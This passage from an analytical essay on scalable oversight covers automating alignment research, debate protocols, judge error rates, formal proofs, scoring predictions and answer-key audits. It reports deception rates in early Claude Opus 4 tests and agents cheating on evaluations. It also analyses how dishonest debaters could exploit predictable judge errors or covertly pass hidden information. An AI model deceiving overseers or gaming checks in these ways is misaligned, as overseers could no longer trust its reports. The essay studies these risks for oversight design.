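Ten more papers of the same kind barely reduce the risk, while a single test that doesn't depend on the theory nearly halves it. The final figure depends almost entirely on how likely the theory is to be wrong, which none of the ten papers tests. Someone has to judge that likelihood, and people find such judgments hard to check.

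This part of the argument is arithmetic, so it also holds for human research. It is unclear how often assessors will overlook a shared assumption. Some shared assumptions are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown to everyone involved. Relying on a few key papers simplifies the calculation but makes the assessment depend on whoever chose them.

### Is there time to correct a mistake?

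Science has coped with poor individual judgment because other people build on a claim and notice when it fails. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the ether until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process works well where claims are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. The decisive test of a safety assessment may be deployment, so if the assessment is wrong, a dangerous model could be in use before anyone finds out.

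Scientific errors can take years to correct. The mistaken claim about the fruit fly receptor 18-wheeler stood for five years, without disastrous consequences. In that time, an AI developer that releases several models a year would have deployed many of them.

For current models, though, trial and error has worked fairly well. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, notes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception in tests, and that the company reduced most of these rates before release. Later models did better still. Developers could make these corrections because they could see the failures and survive them. The claim that there will be no time for correction concerns more capable models, so experiments on today's models can't settle it. It is most plausible if capabilities jump between one model and the next, or if a model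 behaves well until it has the power to do serious harm.

### The case for automating it anyway

Leike thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. People could read and understand its work, since alignment research is their own field. If humans could eventually solve the problem, so could the model. It would also be far cheaper. Chen and colleagues put the cost of one of their agents at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid human researchers.

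Judging work is also often much easier than producing it. For example, finding the right ratio of two positive numbers takes some physics, but rejecting a negative answer takes only a moment. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. However, each method came with a score, and it is harder to judge what a good score implies about a different and more powerful model.

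The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that a lot of alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating, although some kinds may be especially hard to evaluate. That record is good for claims that have survived decades of testing but much worse for new papers, about half of which failed when tested on new data in SCORE. A safety assessment of a new model has to rely on new papers, so Carlsmith's optimism fits alignment findings that many groups have time to test better than it fits last month's experiments on an unreleased model.

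Probably the strongest reply is that much alignment research has measurable results. Leike's examples include weak-to-strong training, where researchers can measure how much of the performance gap is recovered, and automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from another and a third scores the result. To test how widely this holds, Chen and colleagues chose ten failures, such as deception and flattery, that public tests already measure. For each, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days looking for ways to retrain a small model.

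The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers also proposed methods, and the agents' best method beat the best human one every time. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Automatic monitoring flagged 2.4 percent of the methods for cheating, usually for repeating the same training in the hope of a better score by chance, but none of the flagged methods was among those reported in the study.

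Chen and colleagues are only partly right that their approach is comparatively safe because it uses an objective test, rather than a fallible human, to decide whether a fix works. People chose the tests after looking at roughly 25 examples and 25 responses for each, and AI judges scored some of the tests. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the samples were so small that a drop of about 10 points could pass. The ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to the hard-to-supervise work that concerns Bowkis and colleagues.

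Where no test exists, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and refining it until it is hard to cheat. This is the weakest part of the case, and Leike admits that his team made little progress on tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) argues that any sign of good research becomes a target once an automatic reviewer rewards it, and that no list of signs can prevent this. For example, a result may hold up under many analyses because it is real, or because all the analyses share a flaw in the data. Hullman would still use AI to catch fake citations or numbers that nobody can reproduce, because failing such a check is a clear fault even though passing it proves little. Leike also suggests having models replicate their most interesting results many times,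 which would expose lucky results but not an assumption that every copy shares.

The remaining reply is that people also write to please reviewers, share assumptions and count overlapping evidence twice, so refusing AI help would not make a safety assessment reliable. Bowkis and colleagues agree that human research contains such errors and claim only that those in AI research will probably be harder to find. Nobody has measured that difference. Researchers could do so by giving reviewers alignment studies by people and by agents, with known errors in both, and counting how many errors the reviewers miss in each. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related test, in which agents work on research problems that people solved only after the agents' training data ended, so that examiners know the right answer but the agents do not.

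## Do debate and task decomposition still work when judges make mistakes?

When AI work is too large for a person to judge as a whole, an overseer can have AI systems break it into parts that a person can judge. Debate is the best-developed way to do this. An overseer can deal with judges' random mistakes by putting the same question to several people, but debate copes badly with mistakes that a debater can predict and steer judges towards. Two recent proposals tolerate a small share of these predictable mistakes, but only for conclusions with a lot of overlapping support, and nobody has a good way to measure that share. In two recent experiments, judges did no better than if they had always accepted the stronger model's answer.

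### How a debate narrows a large claim

Suppose an AI system writes a change to a program that is too long for anyone to review in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate about the change might go. A second AI system claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to defend the value. The second disputes one step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the installed version differs from the documented one. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version is installed, without understanding the program.

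In general, a defender splits a claim into smaller ones and a challenger picks one to contest. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human judge. If every claim splits into ten, three rounds produce 1,000 small claims, and the judge looks at one of them.

Debate rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the original claim is false, at least one of its parts must be false. An honest challenger picks that part, then a false part of it, and so on until the judge can see that the remaining claim is false. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, proved that a judge with little time could settle a very large class of problems this way. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge answers the last question correctly.

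### How small error rates add up

If a conclusion rests on 20 judgments and each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The table shows this chance for other cases, also assuming independent errors.

| Judgments | 5% error rate | 1% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
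| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

If the judge made only one of the 20 judgments, picked at random, the verdict would still be wrong only 5 percent of the time. But in a debate, the challenger picks the step to contest. A dishonest challenger who knows which steps the judge gets wrong can contest a true step that the judge will reject, so a sound argument could lose up to 64 percent of the time. A dishonest defender can build a false argument whose only false step is one the judge will accept.

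A debater can steer a judge only through errors it can predict. It can't know in advance which question a tired judge will misread, but it can repeatedly exploit a judge's firm belief that critical damping is always "fastest".

Real people seem to struggle to judge isolated steps. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments from 2020 by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

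The same paper works out what happens when one fallible person questions one AI system. Every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose a check exposes a false claim half the time if the reviewer carries it out properly, which happens 95 percent of the time. In the worst case, a false claim passes one check with probability

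1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

If the reviewer carries out 95 percent of checks properly, it takes eight checks to push the chance of accepting a false claim below 1 percent. A true claim then has at least a 66 percent (0.95⁸) chance of passing all eight. If the reviewer carries out 99 percent of checks properly, seven are enough, and that minimum rises to 93 percent. These figures assume that the AI cannot make the reviewer more error-prone by how it words its answers.

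### Judges who answer at random

In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate, a protocol for erratic judges. They assume that a judge answers yes to each question with a fixed probability, independently each time. For example, a judge might call a contract clause fair 80 percent of the time.

The debate follows a written plan, a set of instructions for reaching a conclusion by asking the judge a long series of questions. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the steps:

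1. The defender states the probability that the answer to the next question is yes.
2. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two together determine which answer the debate will use, so that neither debater can rig it.
3. The challenger lets the step pass or disputes the stated probability.
4. If there is a dispute, the judge answers that one question many times. The defender loses if the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability.

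"Many times" can be a very large number, depending on K, which measures how much the final result can change when all the judge's probabilities shift slightly. Even if K is 1, the published rule requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, enough to detect a gap of 1 in 600. Constants in proofs are often far larger than a practical system would need, but this design is still better suited to a model that imitates a judge and is cheap to run than to a person.

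This protocol can work with a very erratic judge, as long as the plan averages out the noise. But it also defines truth by the judge's probabilities, so if the clause is unfair and the judge calls it fair 80 percent of the time, the debate will reproduce the mistake unless the plan corrects for it. The defender must also be able to write out the whole argument in detail, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues now regard as a significant limitation.

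### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debate can fail even with a perfect judge. In 2020 Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know there is a flaw but neither can locate it. For example, a dishonest defender might claim that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that no range contains one. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime, so they know the claim is false, but finding the factors could take an impractical amount of computing. The challenger can only guess which range to contest, and the defender then divides that range again.

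In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the challenger estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the flaw. The defender then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which, the challenger can give each a probability of 90 percent. The defender earns a large reward only by finding a badly wrong estimate, which is at least as hard for the defender as finding the flaw was for the challenger.

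A dishonest challenger can make a sound argument look weak by slightly underrating each of its claims. If the argument needs 20 claims to be true and the challenger rates each at 95 percent, the whole argument looks only 36 percent likely, although no single estimate is far off. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the defender's argument to be stable. Suppose each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, whatever the pattern of errors.

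One example is the claim that most studies find a certain drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 20 of its claims to be true has a ρ of 20.

Stability affects the protocol's usefulness more than its safety. An honest defender with an unstable argument may lose, but a dishonest defender still can't gain, on average, from a false one. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to proof-checking software.

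Stable arguments may be rarer than the drug example suggests. Based on SCORE's replications, the claimed effect was absent or reversed in a roughly estimated 30 to 46 percent of positive social science claims, more than the quarter that a two-thirds majority can tolerate. The protocol also needs each step to involve only a few claims, because the bound on the challenger's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims. Going from five claims to ten multiplies the bound by about 65,000, so a debate about a whole literature would have to group the studies first.

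The theorem treats the judge's last answer as correct. It is also an example of expert error, since an earlier version defined stability incorrectly. This made the main result invalid until three new co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### A small share of errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about the judge. The judge may be systematically wrong on up to a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

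In Irving's solution, the challenger marks up to a fraction ε of the possible questions and may replace the judge's answer to any of them. A defender who still wins must have an argument that holds even when the errors fall in the worst possible places.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1 percent, so the challenger can replace ten answers. An argument that needs 20 particular answers fails, because the challenger only has to replace one of them. An argument that needs a majority of 30 answers and has 27 survives, because 17 remain after the challenger replaces ten. In practice, no list could cover every question, so Irving proposes keeping a frozen copy of the challenger and asking it about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on sample questions shows whether it objects too often.

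The share of questions that judges get wrong depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could lead them to strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1 percent. Irving notes that developers can see which questions debaters reach, but they still have to assume how accurate the judge is on those questions.

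Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI safety, asked how to set ε when many questions have no ground truth to compare with. Irving suggested two methods. One is to have larger teams of better experts spend more time on some questions and see how often the original answers change. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly, which Irving admitted "isn't amazing".

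Neither method fully answers the question. More time and expertise will expose careless mistakes, but not a misconception that the better experts share. The second method gives the largest error allowance the developer can support, which could be well below the judge's real error rate.

Dai also pointed out that the questions relevant to a given question may be a tiny fraction of the total. If fewer than 1 percent of possible questions concern a particular drug, the challenger can replace every answer about that drug, and no argument about it can win. Irving's reply did not address this. Narrowing the set of questions would help, but the overseer would then need a separate error rate for each topic.

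*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) uses a similar assumption to remove the need for a second debater. It considers procedures whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers change. If a procedure tolerates 1 percent wrong answers, an AI can fake the result only by falsifying more than 1 percent of them. Checking 100 answers at random would catch at least one fake 63 percent of the time, and checking 500 would do so more than 99 percent of the time. The full method also has to verify that the AI asked the right questions, and it works only for procedures specified in advance.

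Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a procedure more tolerant of judges' mistakes by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. This reduces random errors but not shared misconceptions.

### Honest answers with a hidden purpose

A protocol that tolerates small errors also lets debaters make them deliberately. In doubly-efficient debate, the defender can slightly misstate a probability without losing, because the judge's answers are too noisy to reveal the error. In September 2026 Holland and colleagues showed that a debater could use such misstatements to convey information about something other than the question under debate. In their model, the amount conveyed in each round is small and grows with the square of the misstatement's size, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

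Debaters have a similar freedom in ordinary language. A debater with 50 true points to choose from can pick ten that both win the argument and improve the judge's opinion of, say, a particular company. The verdict is correct and every statement is true, yet the judge may be more biased in the next debate. That would undermine the other theorems, which assume that debating doesn't change how the judge answers.

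Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of consecutive rounds for shading that persists in one direction. This requires more checking, and it reduces but does not eliminate the debater's freedom to shade.

### How sensitivity limits debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives the most precise account of which arguments a debate can test. It shows that the stability number ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a known mathematical quantity. This is the smallest total weight one can assign to the smaller claims so that every set of claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1.

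If a conclusion needs at least two of three claims to be true, and the defender says all three are, the conclusion is false only if at least two of the claims are false. A weight of ½ on each claim makes every pair add up to 1, so the sensitivity, ρ, is 1.5. If the conclusion is false, a challenger who chooses one of the three claims at random will pick a false one at least two thirds of the time, which is 1/ρ. In general, the challenger can always choose claims so that the chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

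| The defender's argument | False claims needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of hitting a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of three claims, all said to be true | 2 | 1.5 | 67% |
| All of three claims | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| All of 20 claims | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| A majority of 99 papers, 66 said to agree | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority of 99 papers, 50 said to agree | 1 | 50 | 2% |

In the new protocol, the defender splits a claim into parts and says which are true. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the defender loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a part at random, with odds based on the weights, and the debate continues with that part. The challenger doesn't need to know which part is false, so obfuscated arguments lose their advantage. Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average.

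With d rounds of splitting, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the limit ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, this minimum is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would expose a false claim about 99 percent of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every part would take about 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions.

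But Li and colleagues assume the judge answers the last question correctly, and repeating the debate gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If one lost debate is enough to reject a claim, an honest defender has to win all 300. A judge with a 5 percent error rate would almost certainly get at least one wrong and reject a true claim. For a true claim to survive 90 percent of the time, the judge's error rate could be no more than about 0.035 percent.

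Independent judges could reach that level. If seven people answer each final question and each independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. That takes 2,100 judgments, which may be feasible for an important question. But if all seven share a blind spot, a dishonest defender can steer the false parts of the argument towards it.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

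The theorems don't cover how real judges behave. Earlier experiments found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single AI adviser, but the researchers had told the adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser is usually right, which makes it easy to trust too much, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct.

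In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question an early OpenAI model whose direct answers were right for three of the four questions, or 75 percent. Their accuracy rose from about 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, still below the model's. Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

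The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to research 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes on each. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, again right 75 percent of the time, before starting their research. Half of them also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, and they scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without the list.

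Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but many of them apparently took support for any part of the AI's explanation as support for its conclusion. This happened even among participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and also scored 73 percent overall. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer hurt accuracy, but the result suggests that an overseer should have some reviewers reach a view before they see the model's answer.

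These participants mostly worked with one adviser, and the models are now old. A more recent study by Carro and colleagues tested actual debates and found that they helped people correct their judgments but did not help weaker AI models correct theirs.

An experiment with AI judges suggests the same thing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, selected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one matched the reference answer. Weak models then judged which answer was right. In one of the methods compared, the two strong models worked together to look for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

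| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Cooperative method | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Guessing between the two answers would have scored 50 percent, so the debates helped these judges only by giving them two answers to choose from. The cooperative method did better largely because it left the decision to the strong models. They agreed in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer all but twice. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly looking for the truth. If both were dishonest, a judge who nearly always accepts their agreement would offer no protection. In another comparison, stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate than with the cooperative method, so the poor result for debate may apply mainly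 to very weak judges.

All of these experiments use expert answers as ground truth. Experts wrote or verified the answers used by Recchia and colleagues, and 168 of the 620 questions in the other experiment came from Humanity's Last Exam, in which audits have found many wrong reference answers. Some judgments recorded as mistakes may therefore be correct. Errors that the judge shares with the answer writer are a worse problem, because if the judge corrected such an error after a debate, the result would be scored as a failure of debate.

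Better data are possible but expensive. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had experts record where a flawed solution goes wrong, so that researchers can tell whether a judge rejected it for the right reason. The experts also judged only 222 of 319 items (70 percent) clear enough to use in one medical set, compared with 382 of 396 (96 percent) in a set based on graduate-level science questions.

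### How much error each protocol can bear

The protocols differ most in how they handle errors that a debater can predict.

| Protocol | Random errors | Predictable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The verdict is wrong about as often as the judge | Almost none: at 5% over 20 steps, up to 64% of sound arguments can lose |
| Doubly-efficient debate | High rates, if the written plan averages them out | Only those that the plan corrects |
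| Prover-estimator debate | No stated allowance at the last question | None at the last question |
| Irving's proposal | Up to the share ε | Up to the share ε, for arguments that survive losing those answers |
| Random checks of one AI | Up to the share that the procedure tolerates | The same share |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | About 0.035% in the example, or 5% with seven independent judges | None at the last question |

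The 5 percent error rate in these examples is manageable if the errors are random. The overseer mainly needs enough independent judges, or a plan for asking important questions more than once.

Predictable errors are a much bigger problem, because debaters trained on human writing will know the common human misconceptions. Only two of the designs allow for such errors, and the allowance has to match the judge's error rate on the questions that debaters reach. With a 1 percent allowance, the challenger in the earlier example could replace ten of 1,000 answers. With 10 percent, which is less than the share of flawed questions in any of the six physics tests, it could replace 100, and an argument would have to survive the loss of any 100 answers. Some well-tested scientific claims might have that much support, but the safety assessment of a new model probably would not.

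Developers could estimate the relevant error rate by training debaters to win on questions with securely known answers, such as mathematical results that a computer has checked. They would then count how often the judge is wrong at the point where each debate ends. This rate might not hold for questions about a model's intentions, but it would be a better guide than the judge's accuracy on ordinary questions.

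## Which oversight designs need less from human agreement?

A debate still ends with a person's verdict, so a common misconception can determine the outcome. Four other designs depend less on people agreeing about the answer. Computer-checked proofs need the least agreement, but they cover only claims that someone can state mathematically. Predictions of new experiments cover much more of science, but noisy results make it slow to tell a good predictor from a bad one. An overseer can also let the AI challenge the answer key, which raised the key's accuracy from 61 to 91 percent in one experiment. The fourth design is to record experts' disagreements instead of forcing a single answer. These last two designs help with many individual mistakes, but neither can reveal a mistake that everyone involved shares.

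### Counterexamples and proofs

A counterexample requires almost no trust in whoever found it. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the rule stretches volume near each point. Where it is not zero, the rule sends neighbouring points to different places. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points go to the same place, however far apart they are.

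In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a rule in three variables that breaks the conjecture. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With u = 1 + xy, it sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

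The determinant is −2 everywhere, which algebra software can confirm in moments. Yet the rule sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, u is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, because about 1,300 coefficients in the determinant have to cancel. It is a nearly ideal case for oversight because it was very hard to find but anyone with some algebra can check it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). The conjecture is still open for two variables.

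Many results can't be established by a single example, so they need a proof. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and decades of research had brought this down to about n^2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because writing out the answer takes n² steps. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

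In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that there is a method for multiplying matrices with exponent 9/4, or 2.25. Several researchers then gave their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. For matrices with 10,000 rows, and ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 2.25 means a billion operations, ten times as many as an exponent of 2.

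Experts were also wrong about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*, mathematicians widely believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid. The company's model disproved this, and a refinement by Will Sawin gives at least n^1.014 such pairs for infinitely many values of n. A rubric that rewarded agreement with expert opinion would have lowered the AI's score on both problems.

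### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed axioms and rules of logic. Someone first writes the theorem as code, and a person or an AI then writes the proof in the same language. OpenAI used a checker called Lean for the exponent. Lean's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many experts find it plausible.

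Lean does not check whether the code states the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would soon notice if they had written a false statement in Lean, because no proof of it would pass. Writing a statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. A theorem that every even prime number greater than 2 has some property is true whatever the property is, because there are no such numbers. An AI could prove it in a line, and Lean would accept the proof.

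An expert can often check the statement quickly, but not always. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Xena reports that stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and that nobody seems to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, which would probably have been impossible if the list had a missing or wrong entry.

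The code can also cover less than the paper. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, and about 45 percent came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13 percent) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. In the proof about matrix multiplication, the code establishes the exponent only for methods that add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, and proves that for every n of at least 2, any method needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

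A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. This is a small case of correlated error, since anyone who had treated the three papers as separate support for the same idea would have counted one mistake three times. The withdrawals make up under 1 percent of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, but that reflects only what people found in a day.

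The costs are modest by the standards of mathematical research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding ten other results at roughly $2,000 of computing, and reports that the same model then wrote the Lean proofs. But large proofs can take a lot of computing power to check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and checking it for Xena required a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

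People may also not understand why a theorem is true even after its proof has been checked. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a researcher discusses an OpenAI proof that builds on their earlier paper. They presume the proof is correct, partly because of the Lean code, but don't yet understand it. The theorem is still safe to use as a reference answer, but people who don't follow an AI's reasoning can't judge whether its next, unchecked argument deserves the same trust.

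Outside mathematics and software, the main obstacle to using formal proofs is stating precisely what to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of "this model is safe to deploy" that most experts would accept. If someone proposed a definition, a checker could verify a proof that a model met it, but people would then argue about the definition.

### Scoring predictions against new experiments

Most scientific claims have no proof, but many lead to predictions that can be tested. An overseer can record an AI's prediction before an experiment is run and score it against the result. The result cannot have been in the AI's training data, and an expert's mistake, such as misremembering damped motion, cannot get into the answer key. Vivalt's test of economics forecasts worked in nearly this way, since the results came out after the models' training data ended.

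Open problems in mathematics allow something similar, because nobody knows the answers but people can check a solution. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research problems and that each selected result averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The 372 problems in the October release are about 9 percent of those 4,000.

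Experiments are noisier than proofs. Suppose an AI predicts an effect size, and the overseer scores it by the squared difference between the prediction and the measured effect. If s is the experiment's standard error, the expected score is

(prediction − true effect)² + s².

The noise adds the same amount to every AI's score, so the true effect is still the best prediction on average. That is a real advantage over a biased human judge. But the noise can easily hide the difference between a good predictor and a poor one. Take two AI systems whose predictions typically miss the true Cohen's d by 0.05 and 0.10:

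| | 50 people per group | 1,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (s) | 0.20 | 0.045 |
| Better AI's expected score (lower is better) | 0.0425 | 0.0045 |
| Worse AI's expected score | 0.0500 | 0.0120 |
| Experiments needed to tell them apart | about 160 | about 22 |

The last row assumes that the two systems' errors are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and it requires a difference of twice its margin of random error. With small experiments, an AI that is twice as accurate looks only slightly better. Even so, 160 small experiments need about 16,000 people in all, while 22 large ones need 44,000, so running many small experiments is cheaper if participants are the main cost.

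A larger sample in one laboratory helps only if the noise is random. It doesn't reduce differences between laboratories, like those in the Brazilian project. If laboratories typically differ by 0.2, each laboratory's result is uncertain by at least that much however many people take part, so the overseer needs more laboratories.

A fault that every laboratory shares is harder to deal with. In every laboratory that used impure lipopolysaccharide in fruit flies, an AI that predicted the misleading result would have scored well, and an AI that knew the biology would have scored badly. Scoring on outcomes rewards an AI for predicting what an experiment will show, even when that result is misleading. An overseer could limit this problem by testing the same claim with methods that have different weaknesses and looking for AI systems that do well on all of them.

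Experiments can also take too long. A clinical trial can take years, and developers release several models a year, so a model may be retired before the results arrive. Overseers can save time by using finished experiments with unpublished results, provided the results stay secret. Someone also has to choose the experiments. An AI that chose its own could pick easy ones, and an AI that helped run an experiment could influence the result it had predicted.

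### Letting the AI challenge the answer key

A strong AI may be the first to notice mistakes in an answer key. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduced audit-then-score, in which every reference answer comes with a written justification and can be revised. When an AI disagrees with an answer, it submits its own answer and evidence. An auditor, who can be a human expert or another AI, compares the two justifications and changes the key if the AI's is stronger. The AI receives its score only after this audit.

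The experiment used AI-written research reports in fields such as public health and control theory. PhD-level specialists who had published in the area each chose the three reports they felt most confident about, then judged whether the wider literature supported individual sentences. To measure their accuracy, the researchers hid 143 sentences with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They had planted an error in 120 of these, such as reversing cause and effect. The other 23 were narrow claims that they had checked against the cited source.

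| Round | What the experts did | Sentences needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | Audited a simple GPT-4.1 agent | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | Audited a more thorough GPT-4.1 agent | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | Audited the same agent running on GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. Most of that time went into the original answers, and about a third went into the three audit rounds, which removed roughly three quarters of the errors on the hidden sentences.

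Someone who called every hidden sentence unsupported would have reached 84 percent accuracy, well above the experts working alone, because 84 percent of those sentences contained a planted error. Only 27 percent of the other sentences in the test set were unsupported. The experiment therefore mostly measured how well people spot planted errors, and their accuracy on ordinary sentences could be higher or lower.

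Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues also compared each expert's verdict before and after seeing an agent's. Converted to counts, the results match the first audit round:

| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Sentences | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
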